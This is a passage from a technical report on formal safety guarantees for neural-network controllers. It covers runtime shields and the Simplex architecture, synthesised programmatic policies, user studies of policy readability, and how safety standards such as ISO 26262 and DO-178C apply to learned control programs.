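A statistical guarantee holds only for runs drawn from the same distribution as the test runs. Suppose a car fails in 1% of its runs on wet roads and never on dry ones. If 1% of the test runs are on wet roads, its failure rate is 1 in 10,000. In a month when 30% of journeys are on wet roads, the rate is 30 times as high, although neither the car nor the policy has changed. The runs must also be independent, because a thousand runs in the same afternoon's weather give little evidence about other weather.

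The model gap, which is the difference between the simulator and reality, adds to the bound on the failure rate. If the simulated and real probabilities of every event differ by at most τ, then a failure rate of at most ε in simulation implies a rate of at most ε + τ in reality. With ε = 0.0001 and τ = 0.04, the real failure rate could be as high as 4.01%, and more simulated runs would not reduce τ.

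In *PCA-DDReach*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2025) account for such a shift. They train small networks to predict a run from its start state, compute the set of all predictions, and then enlarge it to allow for prediction errors. They choose how much to enlarge it by measuring the errors on fresh runs and sorting them by size. For a simulated powertrain with 27 state variables, they wanted a set that contains a new run with 95% probability. With 10,000 fresh runs and no shift, they could have used roughly the 9,500th smallest error. Allowing for a shift of 4 percentage points meant using roughly the 9,900th, which makes the set larger.

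For a quadcopter with 12 variables, Hashemi and colleagues aimed for 99.99%, which leaves room for a shift of at most 0.01 percentage points, and they assumed no shift. The resulting set covers many more variables than most exact proofs can handle, but it relies on the simulator being almost perfect. They also simulated the "real" systems, so nobody has measured how large the shift would be on a physical machine. The sampled check of the heating tree has a similar weakness because it relies on a learned model of the building.

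Testing the real machine avoids relying on a simulator, but the test conditions must still be representative. If each run takes a minute, 138,000 runs take 96 days of continuous testing. A single crash would end the count of failure-free runs and might destroy the machine.

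## Can a verified program guard a neural network instead of replacing it?

A machine can keep its neural network and still have a safety proof if a small verified program can override the network. In each control cycle, the network proposes an action, and a monitor uses the plant model to predict the next state. If that state lies inside an invariant that engineers have proved for the program, the machine carries out the action. Otherwise, the program chooses the action. The monitor and the program together form a shield.

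A plant that starts inside the invariant stays there, whether the network or the program chooses the action. Nobody has to analyse the network.

### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers used this arrangement long before anyone applied it to neural networks. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, traces it to Sha's Simplex architecture of 2001. Simplex combines an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Its original purpose was to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems without endangering those systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025).

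The monitor also needs a rule for switching back to the network. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows this once the system is safe and stable again. If the same limit governs both switches, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which Nesti and colleagues warn can make the system unstable. One remedy is to leave a gap between the limits. For example, a car might hand over to the safe controller when its spare braking distance falls to zero, and return to the network only when it has two metres to spare.

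The braking car from the earlier proofs shows what a monitor does in a single cycle. The car travels at 20 m/s, 35 metres from an obstacle. Its brakes slow it at 6 m/s², a cycle lasts 0.1 seconds, and the invariant requires enough distance to stop. The monitor's verdict depends on what the network proposes:

| Proposed action | Speed after the cycle | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Verdict |
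|---|---|---|---|---|
| accelerate at 2 m/s² | 20.2 m/s | 32.99 m | 34.00 m | replace with full braking |
| hold the speed | 20.0 m/s | 33.00 m | 33.33 m | replace with full braking |
| brake at 1 m/s² | 19.9 m/s | 33.005 m | 33.001 m | allow |
| brake at 6 m/s² | 19.4 m/s | 33.03 m | 31.36 m | allow |

The monitor allows gentle braking because the car can still stop afterwards, even though the safe program would brake six times as hard. ModelPlex's controller monitors work on the same principle but start from a human-written model and proof.

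### Finding the program and its invariant together

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, automated the construction of such a shield. They start with a trained network and a sketch of the program, usually a weighted sum of the state variables. The search then runs as follows:

1. All the weights start at zero. The software shifts them randomly in both directions, simulates each version, and moves towards the one whose actions are closer to the network's. Entering an unsafe state costs a large penalty.
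2. A solver looks for a polynomial E that is positive in every unsafe state, zero or negative in every start state, and never increases from one step to the next. This is a barrier certificate with the signs reversed, and the states with E ≤ 0 form an invariant.
3. If the solver finds no such polynomial, the software halves the region of start states around one chosen state and repeats steps 1 and 2 for the smaller region.
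4. If the solver succeeds, the software stores the program with its invariant. It then looks for a start state that no stored invariant contains. This state is the counterexample that begins the next round.

The search ends when the invariants together contain every start state. It may also run forever, because the regions can keep shrinking.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with an oscillator whose position x and velocity y follow

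x′ = y,  y′ = −0.6y − x − x³ + a,

where a is the controller's action. It starts with x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2, and both must stay between −5 and 5. The first program, a = 0.39x − 1.41y, came with an invariant that left out some start states, including x = 2.249, y = 2. Starting from that state, the search found a second program whose invariant contains it. The result is an if-then-else program:

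```
if (x, y) is in region 1:        a = 0.39*x - 1.41*y
else if (x, y) is in region 2:   a = 0.88*x - 2.34*y
```

The formulas for the action are easy to read, but the conditions are not. The condition for region 1 uses a fourth-degree polynomial with 12 terms, and few engineers could tell from it which states the region contains.

The network also helps in finding the program. Zhu and colleagues tried to train a linear controller directly for a pendulum whose commands had to stay between −1 and 1, but failed despite much tuning. They quickly found a linear program that met the same limit when they used a trained network as the teacher.

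### How often the shield stepped in

Zhu and colleagues tested 15 simulated systems, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. In seven of them the network never failed and the shield never intervened. The other eight had failures, and the shield prevented them all. The table shows one system without failures and seven with them. The last column gives the average number of steps before the system settled:

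| System | State variables | Programs in the shield | Failures of the network alone | Interventions | Extra running time | Steps to settle: shielded network / program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC motor | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.0% | 11.9 / 12.2 |
| Quadcopter | 2 | 2 | 182 | 185 | 6.4% | 7.2 / 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 3 | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44.2 / 58.6 |
| CartPole | 4 | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681 / 1,913 |
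| Self-driving car | 4 | 1 | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 146 / 514 |
| Four-car platoon | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 3.2% | 7.6 / 9.6 |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 1 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 38.5 / 55.4 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 1 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 694 / 1,135 |

Each system made five million decisions, so even the 1,799 interventions on CartPole were only 0.04% of the total. On the filtered oscillator the share was 1.9%, and about a quarter of those interventions were unnecessary. One failure can also require many interventions. In the eight-car platoon, the network's next action after a correction was often unsafe too, so the shield had to keep correcting until the cars reached a state the network could handle.

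The shielded network settled faster than the program alone on all 15 systems, and almost three times as fast on CartPole. This is the main argument for keeping the network. But the comparison leaves out the unshielded network, so it doesn't show how much the shield slowed the network down.

The systems with 16 and 18 variables are much larger than most of those in the earlier proofs. Polynomial certificates grow more slowly than a grid of cells. A fourth-degree polynomial in 16 variables has 4,845 coefficients, whereas a grid with ten cells per variable would have ten thousand trillion cells. But the degree has to stay low, because an eighth-degree polynomial in 16 variables has 735,471 coefficients. For the eight-car platoon, the solver found no invariant of that degree within two hours. Higher-degree polynomials describe the safe region more closely, which reduces interventions, but they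 also slow the monitor. For the self-driving car, going from degree 4 to degree 8 reduced interventions by only 4% and raised the extra running time from 7% to 27%.

The "Quadcopter" has only two state variables, so results on it are weak evidence of how the method would work on a real drone with twelve. The proofs also approximate motion as a series of straight-line steps, each 0.01 seconds long in the experiments, so the guarantee doesn't cover what happens within a step.

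When the plant or the safety rule changes, replacing a shield is faster than replacing a network. Zhu and colleagues made a pendulum 0.3 kg heavier, after which its network failed in 77 of 1,000 runs. A new shield prevented these failures and took under ten minutes to build, while training such a network took at least 25 minutes. They also added an obstacle for a self-driving car. The new shield kept the car safe, but it had to step in 108,320 times because the network had never learned to avoid the obstacle.

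### Keeping training safe as well

Zhu and colleagues build the shield after training, which is too late if the network learns on a real machine. A fixed shield could protect the machine during training, but the network would learn nothing from the steps where the shield acts, because the outcome of those steps doesn't depend on what the network proposed.

REVEL, the method that Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) present in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, updates the shield as the network improves. It builds on PROPEL, which alternates between a flexible policy and a program, and adds a safety proof to every round. An engineer first supplies a safe program, which may perform badly, and its invariant. REVEL then repeats three steps:

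1. Lift: a neural network learns to imitate the present program.
2. Update: ordinary reinforcement learning improves the network while the program and its invariant shield it.
3. Project: the software looks for a new program that imitates the improved network and is provably safe. This program becomes the next shield.

The programs consist of linear formulas, each for its own region of states. To make a program more flexible, the software splits a region in two and fits a formula to each half. Before training changes a formula's coefficients, the software verifies a small range of values around the current ones all at once, and training must stay within that range. After each change, it verifies a new range. The verifier therefore never has to examine a network. Anderson and colleagues note that the best network verifiers could not verify any of their networks within half an hour.

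They tested REVEL on ten simulated tasks against two learning methods without such proofs. DDPG, a standard algorithm, received a penalty for each safety violation. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) treats violations as a cost to keep below a limit. Both broke the safety rule during training on eight of the ten tasks. These are the average violations per training run on five tasks, along with the time REVEL spent on its shields:

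| Task | DDPG | CPO | REVEL's time on shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 4 | 673 | 56 seconds |
| Pendulum | 92 | 9,906 | 113 seconds |
| Mountain car | 0 | 4 | 1.5 hours |
| Driving with disturbances | 1,130 | 8,526 | 3.6 hours |
| Driving a loop around an obstacle | 4,956 | 22 | 4.4 hours |

REVEL performed about as well as DDPG or better on seven of the ten tasks. It outperformed a fixed shield on only four, so the extra hours of verification did not improve performance on the other six. In cruise control, where updating the shield helped, the car with the fixed shield slowed down early, while REVEL's car closed the gap sooner, braked later and still avoided a crash.

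The guarantee covers a limited number of steps and depends on a worst-case model, which gives a set containing every state that could follow an action. Anderson and colleagues wrote these models by hand, and REVEL doesn't revise them as it learns. On a real machine, the model would have to be right before training begins, when engineers may know least about how the machine behaves.

### Smaller shields with a weaker guarantee

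Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, wanted a shield that uses less computing power and interferes less often. Their method, Aegis, drops the polynomial. For a simulated quadcopter whose state consists of an angle and an angular velocity, the complete shield is

```
safe = -0.48*angle - 1.29*rate
if abs(proposed - safe) > 0.59:   command = safe
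else:                             command = proposed
```

where "rate" stands for the angular velocity. Aegis derives the linear formula from a linear approximation of the plant. It then computes the start states from which this formula keeps the plant safe for unlimited time, and adjusts the weights until none is missing. The threshold comes from a separate search that runs the system in simulation and looks for a value with no violations and few unnecessary interventions.

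Averaged over eight simulated systems, with the same number of runs and steps as before, the results were:

| | Network alone | Zhu and colleagues' shield | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs out of 1,000 | 79 | 0 | 0 |
| Interventions | none | 473 | 313 |
| Extra running time | none | 2.76 s | 1.28 s |
| Extra memory | none | 3.34 MB | 0.85 MB |
| Time to build the shield | none | 337 s | 112 s |

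The savings matter on a small embedded computer, but the guarantee is weaker. Aegis proves only that its linear formula is safe when the formula alone controls the plant. A command that differs from a safe one by less than the threshold isn't necessarily safe, especially if the network keeps deviating in the same direction.

Suppose that the safe program shrinks a deviation x by 10% per step, and that the shield lets the network add up to 0.22 each time:

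new x = 0.9x + 0.22.

Starting from zero, x rises towards 2.2. If the safety limit is 2, the plant crosses it at step 23 without any intervention. With a threshold of 0.19, x could never exceed 1.9. An engineer could therefore include the threshold in the proof by treating the difference it permits as a disturbance, but Shi and colleagues choose the threshold by simulation. Even if 1,000 new runs produced no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence.

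If this number is badly chosen, a guarded network can be less safe than an unguarded one. When they chose the thresholds at random in their own experiments, an average of 117 runs out of 1,000 were unsafe, compared with 79 for networks without any shield.

The shield also slowed the networks more than the number of interventions suggests. On average, the networks took 13.3 steps to settle alone and 23.6 with Aegis, while the shield programs alone took 25.1. The networks lost most of their advantage over the programs, although the shield intervened less than once every three runs on average. Shi and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff for safety but don't explain how so few interventions could have such a large effect.

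### Guards on real machines

Nesti and colleagues tested a Simplex guard on a physical Furuta pendulum, which a rotating arm keeps upright, and on an AgileX Scout Mini, a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner. The guard protects each machine from the network's bad decisions and from faults in the surrounding software. The network runs under an ordinary operating system such as Linux, while the monitor, the backup controller, and the sensor and motor functions run in a separate, protected part of the same chip. If the network's command arrives late, the backup controller can act instead.

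For the pendulum, the monitor uses a region from which control theory shows the backup can restore balance. For the rover, Nesti and colleagues set a safety envelope, which can limit its speed and its distance from obstacles, because they say equations covering every unsafe situation are hard to write in complex cases. They report that the guard handled unsafe behaviour by the learned components on both machines, but the rover's limits are based on engineering judgement and don't amount to an invariant. The backup controllers came from classical control, whereas Zhu and colleagues found their programs by search.

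Bohrer and colleagues' small wheeled robot for VeriPhy is another hardware example, with a simpler rule and a stronger proof. *GURU* also cites work that applies run-time guards to aircraft and spacecraft. But a limited literature search, covering 2025 and 2026 as well as earlier years, found no synthesised programmatic shield flown or driven on a real vehicle. Zhu, Anderson, Shi and their colleagues all worked in simulation.

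Recent research on vehicles is extending guards. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses over-caution in mobile robots. A guard can allow the network only as much freedom as the proved region of its backup controller, so the paper uses several backup controllers and constructs the region to suit the situation. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies guards to perception, where a learned component and a safety component cooperate.

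### When to guard and when to replace

A guard is attractive when a network performs much better than any program that engineers can prove safe. The guard's safety proof remains valid if they retrain the network or buy one whose weights they can't inspect, as long as the plant and the safety rule stay the same. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends run-time guards because complete verification of realistic learned systems is not yet feasible.

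The guard needs sensors, computing time and maintenance for as long as the network is in control, and it must finish its check within every cycle. A programmatic policy with its own proof doesn't need a guard to override it, though monitors may still be worthwhile to detect when the model used in the proof is wrong.

Guards can also interact badly with the rest of the machine. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving vehicle whose safety system braked when the vehicle strayed from its path near an obstacle. To protect the steering, another component limited how quickly the vehicle could steer at low speed. In a tight turn, the vehicle strayed from its path and the safety system slowed it down, which restricted the steering further and made it stray more. It could get stuck in the middle of an intersection, stopping and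 starting. Each component worked as its designers intended, and the problem came from how they had set certain parameters.

A guard that enforces a safety property doesn't ensure that the system makes progress. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most driving guards check for immediate dangers such as collisions, but not whether the vehicle can still complete its journey.

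With a guard, the proof doesn't have to cover the network, but it depends on the plant model just as much as it would if the program replaced the network. A guard that assumes good brakes therefore fails on a wet road, as the braking rule did.

The greatest loss in guarding a network instead of replacing it is readability. In one of Zhu and colleagues' pendulum experiments, the shield made 414 of five million decisions, and the network made the rest. An engineer who read the shield's program would learn what the machine does near the edge of the safe region, but little about its ordinary behaviour.

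Replacement therefore suits slow, well-understood plants where a program performs about as well as a network. Examples include building heating, many industrial processes and the DC motor above, where the program needed only 0.3 more steps to settle. A guard suits fast machines for which a network is clearly better and a simple safe action exists, such as stopping a ground robot. A quadrotor can't simply stop, so its backup has to keep it in the air, and an engineer needs an invariant for flight before the guard is useful. Guarding only the upper layer, such as by keeping the target position inside a permitted area, is easier but relies on the lower layer to fly safely.

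Engineers can also put a shield around a readable policy. For example, König and colleagues never saw the CartPole tree fail but couldn't prove it safe, so a simpler program with a proved invariant could guard it. People could then read the tree to understand normal behaviour, and the safety proof would need to cover only the simpler program. None of the shield studies described here tried this combination.

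## Can engineers and certifiers read and accept these programs?

An engineer may read a control program to predict what it will do next, to find a fault in it or to correct one. Someone who can do one of these can't necessarily do the others. Take the faulty version of the braking tree from the unlimited-time proof:

```
if d > 50 and v <= 25:   accelerate at 2
else:                    brake at 6
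```

Almost anyone who reads the program can see that it will make a car accelerate when the car is 53 metres from an obstacle and travelling at 25 m/s. To recognise this as a fault, the reader has to know about the brakes and the control cycle and work out that the car needs 55.4 metres to stop. Once someone has found the fault, changing the threshold from 50 to 60 takes a few seconds.

### How well people predict a program's actions

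User studies have mostly tested whether people can predict a policy's actions. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, 34 people worked out by hand which acceleration and lane change a driving policy would choose for given inputs. Each person did this three times with each of three policy formats: a decision tree, a tree written out as a paragraph of rules, and a neural network. They were more accurate with the tree than with the network, and much faster with either the tree or the paragraph than with the network. A picture of the traffic didn't help. Practice didn't help either, and accuracy was highest on the first attempt, perhaps because people got tired or because the later questions involved more cars.

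*Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2021) compared readable forms of a policy with each other. In the study, 231 online participants watched short clips of a simulated car on a three-lane motorway and predicted the car's next actions from five options. They did four of these tasks without help, then four with a description of the car's policy. The description was a decision tree, an if-else program, a plain text or a simplified text, and each person saw only one kind.

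People answered about 1.3 more of the four questions correctly with the tree than with the simplified text, and 1.1 more than with the plain text. Another score, from −8 to 8, measured how much the description had helped, taking confidence into account. The tree scored 2.5 points higher than the simplified text, and the program scored 1.4 points higher than the simplified text.

Participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program, and those with little programming experience also predicted better with it. One participant who had received the program called it "functionally useless". Participants who had first seen a video of the car reaching the finish had a better attitude towards the description than those who had seen it crash, although the policy was the same in both videos.

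Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, give a fuller account of what appears to be the same study. They warn that explanations people can't follow may create a false sense of security, so a reviewer's comfort with a program doesn't show that they understand it. To test understanding, a certifier could ask reviewers to predict the program's action in a few situations and compare their answers with what it does.

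Even correct predictions can come with little understanding. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, asked 50 people to trace a decision tree that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man. A neural network first compresses the screen into 16 numbers, and the tree tests those numbers. One path through the tree is

F13 > 0.81,  F7 ≤ 1.97,  F11 ≤ 20.08  →  action 7.

Anyone who can compare two numbers can follow this path, but F13 has no known meaning, so the reader can't tell whether Ms. Pac-Man is fleeing a ghost or chasing a pellet. Qian and colleagues hope to give the features meanings in future work. A readable driving program could have the same problem if its inputs came from a camera network.

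These trees are also approximate copies of neural networks, so reading a tree is misleading if the network stays in control. On the LunarLander task, one tree chose the same action as its network in 78% of states but earned only 46% of the network's reward.

### Finding and correcting faults

*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a similar tracing task, in which 15 people predicted the decisions of CartPole policies. None of these studies tested whether people could find a fault hidden in a program, which would be closer to a certifier's job.

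Some faults in the programs in earlier sections are visible in the code. The formula that balanced a real pole can divide by zero, and the program for catching a ball contains a test that is always true. But a reader can't tell from the code that the braking threshold of 50 is faulty, because it is wrong only for a car with particular brakes. Reading alone is therefore more likely to reveal mistakes in logic or arithmetic than a rule that doesn't suit the plant.

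There is stronger evidence that people can correct these programs, although it comes from researchers repairing their own. Bastani and colleagues fixed their Pong tree by adding one test, and An and colleagues' software replaced individual heating settings. In both cases, software had found the fault first. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also claims that people can explain and edit its tree programs.

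### Measuring readability without people

User studies are expensive, so some researchers use substitutes. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) used the time a policy takes to compute one action as a proxy for the effort of working out that action, and the size of its code in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. They distilled neural networks into about 40,000 smaller policies, including decision trees with up to 128 nodes and networks with two layers of up to 16 units.

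For a fair comparison, the policies were rewritten as plain Python with every multiplication and comparison written out. Without this step, policies of the same type looked almost equally readable whatever their size, because library functions hid the individual operations. After rewriting, trees ran faster than networks, but some networks took up less space than trees with a similar number of parameters. No type was best on every task; a small network gave the best balance of reward and readability on LunarLander, and a tree did on Pong. On Seaquest, a video game with 180 state variables, none of the small policies reached the pass mark.

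These measurements agree with older user studies that Kohler and colleagues cite, but don't account for what the terms in a program mean to a reader. Renaming "distance" to "F13" would make a program much harder to understand without making it slower or longer.

*Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023) uses language models to score how interpretable a program is. One model describes the program in English, another tries to rebuild it from the description, and the score measures how similar the two programs are. Deliberately obscured programs scored lower, as expected. A high score shows that a language model can describe the code, but a plant engineer may still miss a fault in it.

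### What happens as trees get deeper

None of the user studies above varied a tree's depth to see how quickly accuracy falls, but simple arithmetic shows what to expect. Suppose that a reader makes a mistake at one test in 50 and needs 30 seconds to check a leaf. For a full tree, this gives:

| Depth | Leaves | Chance of tracing one action correctly | Time to check every leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 92% | 8 minutes |
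| 7 | 128 | 87% | about an hour |
| 10 | 1,024 | 82% | 8.5 hours |

As a tree grows, tracing one action gets gradually harder, but reading the whole tree soon becomes impractical. At the same speed, reading the Tucson heating tree, which has 1,646 leaves, would take almost 14 hours. The motorway program is a lopsided tree with 65 nodes and a depth of 34. It is short enough to read in full, but a reader would trace its longest path correctly only half the time.

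The trees in the motorway prediction study had at most 15 nodes, so the study doesn't show how people would cope with hundreds. Keeping a program that small can reduce its performance. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, trees for LunarLander have a linear formula in each leaf. They scored 190 with one input per formula, 258 with two and 301 with all eight. A successful landing requires 200, so the easiest version to read fell just short.

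### A language model explains a scheduling program

If people find text easier to accept than code, a language model could translate the program for them. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) tried this in *Scheduling That Speaks* with programs for job-shop scheduling, where each factory job must visit several machines in a fixed order and the aim is to finish the last job as early as possible. A bad schedule wastes time and is not usually dangerous, but the same kind of explanation could accompany a safety-critical program.

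The method searches for a program structure with at most four levels and tunes its constants in simulation. At each step, the program picks one of five scheduling rules that factories already use. This is one of the learned programs:

```
if 1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0:
    take the job with the most work remaining
else if -1.11 - 0.24*LD + 1.66*AM + 1.35*AO - 1.98*JD + 1.46*ST > 0:
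    take the job with the fewest operations left
else:
    take the job with the shortest next operation
```

AM is the share of machines that are free, and AO is the share of operations that are available. LD measures inequality between the loads on the machines, JD between the remaining times of the jobs, and ST between the lengths of the operations still to schedule. Each of these three is the largest value minus the smallest, divided by the largest, so zero means all the values are equal.

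On the largest problems, with 100 jobs and 20 machines, the programs' schedules took 1.0% longer than the best known schedules. Those from a PPO network that chose among the same rules took 7.1% longer.

Hu and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4.1 this program with definitions of all its variables and asked for an explanation. According to the model's summary, the program picks the job with the most work remaining when many operations are available and "resources are balanced". If "resources" means the machines, the claim about balance is backwards. LD rises as the machine loads become less equal, and its weight in the first condition is positive, so imbalance makes this choice more likely.

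A numerical example confirms this. If AM, JD and ST are 0.5 and AO is 0.3, the first sum is −0.40 + 0.79·LD. With fairly balanced machines (LD = 0.2), the sum is −0.24 and the program takes the job with the shortest next operation. With unbalanced machines (LD = 0.8), it is 0.23 and the program takes the job with the most work remaining. The paper calls LD "machine load balance" although it measures imbalance, which may have misled the model.

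Hu and colleagues suggest checking that an explanation mentions only variables in the program and gets the sign of each weight right. This check could have caught the error, but they don't report running it. They plot 20,000 sampled decisions under the heading of policy verification, and the three choices form separate clusters, but the plot doesn't prove any property of the program or the factory. They also didn't test the explanation on people, though they recommend user studies.

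The explanation therefore provides no assurance by itself, and someone still has to check it against the program. The preference for text in the motorway study suggests that readers may believe a fluent mistake. Software can produce safer text by using a fixed template to turn each path through a tree into a sentence. In the study with 34 people, paragraphs produced this way did about as well as the trees. An engineer can still use a language model's statements by turning them into questions for a solver, such as whether a more balanced factory can ever make the first condition true.

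### What safety standards require

Safety standards regulate how engineers develop control software and what evidence they keep. IEC 61508 is the general standard for industrial control systems, ISO 26262 applies to road vehicles, and DO-178C covers software in aircraft. All three require more evidence where a failure could do more harm. The details differ, but under each standard engineers must write down what the software has to do, trace these requirements to the code and tests, show how much of the code the tests exercise and that the software finishes on time, and control every later change.

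Small programs have a clear advantage in structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests exercise. The strictest common criterion is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For the braking tree, three tests are enough:

| Distance | Speed | Correct action |
|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 20 m/s | accelerate |
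| 40 m | 20 m/s | brake |
| 70 m | 30 m/s | brake |

In a typical neural network, the same few lines of code multiply and add numbers for every input, so a handful of tests may cover all of the code while testing only a tiny part of the network's behaviour. Running the same tests on a decision tree at least shows which rules have been tested.

Full coverage still doesn't make the tree safe. The version with the faulty threshold of 50 metres passes all three tests. The criterion is even weaker for programs with weighted sums, because a sum of five variables counts as a single condition. Three tests, one for each outcome, cover the whole scheduling program, even though it has 12 learned constants.

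Running time is also easy to bound if the program has no loops, because the processor never does more work than the longest path requires. This advantage over neural networks is limited, because an ordinary network of fixed size also does about the same amount of arithmetic every time. A program written by a language model may contain loops or searches whose length depends on the input, and an engineer would have to cap their length. A certifier needs the worst-case time on the actual processor, so average times, such as those Kohler and colleagues measured, are not enough.

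Change control depends on whether engineers edit the program or retrain it. A reviewer can see exactly which situations an edited leaf affects, but retraining may change almost everything, as it did with Kresse and colleagues' cruise controllers. The scheduling method trains a new program for each scheduling problem, which would mean a new review every time. Engineers also have to record the simulator, reward and training settings, because they can't reproduce the program without them.

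### Rules written for machine learning

These standards were developed for software that people write from requirements. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on artificial intelligence in road vehicles. The European aviation regulator EASA has published concept papers on machine learning, which introduce "learning assurance", meaning evidence about the data and the training process. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint group to write an aviation standard for the same purpose.

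It is reasonable to review and test a finished decision tree under the standards for ordinary code. But the tree's thresholds came from training, and the code doesn't explain their values, so a certifier has good reason to ask about the training too, even if a manufacturer argues that the ordinary standards are enough. The studies discussed so far don't show whether any authority has approved a learned control program for a safety function.

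Two EU laws may also apply to these programs. The 2023 Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment of safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". A program that keeps learning in the machine has such behaviour, but one that stays fixed after delivery arguably doesn't. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products that need outside assessment. The Act's introduction excludes systems whose rules come solely from people, so a learned rule doesn't fit that exclusion, however readable it is. A manufacturer would need to check both laws for later changes and deadlines.

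### Where the requirements come from

The hardest question for a learned program is which requirement each rule fulfils. A reward isn't a list of requirements, because it lets the learner trade one aim against another. The motorway experiments in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* show the difference. The reward combined speed, time taken, distance from other cars, correct exits, emergency braking and unsafe lane changes. These are the results for five decision trees and two of the neural networks, with the unsafe lane changes added up over ten runs:

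| Policy | Constants | Average reward | Unsafe lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, 2 leaves, 1 input per formula | 15 | 879 | 14 |
| Tree, 2 leaves, 2 inputs per formula | 23 | 900 | 7 |
| Tree, 4 leaves, 1 input per formula | 33 | 859 | 30 |
| Tree, 4 leaves, 2 inputs per formula | 49 | 911 | 0 |
| Tree, 8 leaves, 1 input per formula | 69 | 872 | 9 |
| Small network | 46 | 907 | 13 |
| Medium network | 862 | 901 | 0 |

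The best tree had the highest reward and made no unsafe lane changes. But someone choosing between the two networks by reward alone would pick the one that made 13 unsafe lane changes over the one that made none. The smallest tree has only 15 constants and still made 14 unsafe lane changes. Requiring that the car never change lanes without a sufficient gap would have ruled out five of the seven policies, regardless of their reward.

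Engineers can instead begin with a written policy. Tambwekar and colleagues collected 200 driving policies for a taxi task and 200 for a motorway task, each described by a person both as a tree and in English. They trained software to turn the English into a tree, which reinforcement learning then improved. The software reproduced the whole tree correctly in 87% of cases for the taxi task and 81% for the motorway task. Someone would therefore have to check the tree after translation, and again after training, because training can alter the rules the person wrote.

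Another way is to write the safety requirements separately and check the finished program against them. This works well for the braking tree. Its 60-metre threshold may have come from training, but it meets the requirement derived from the physics of braking. If the real brakes are as good as that requirement assumes, the certifier can accept the threshold without knowing why training produced 60 metres rather than 58. Someone other than the program's author should write the requirements, so that a misunderstanding like the one about the gripper's sensor doesn't end up in both the requirements and the program.
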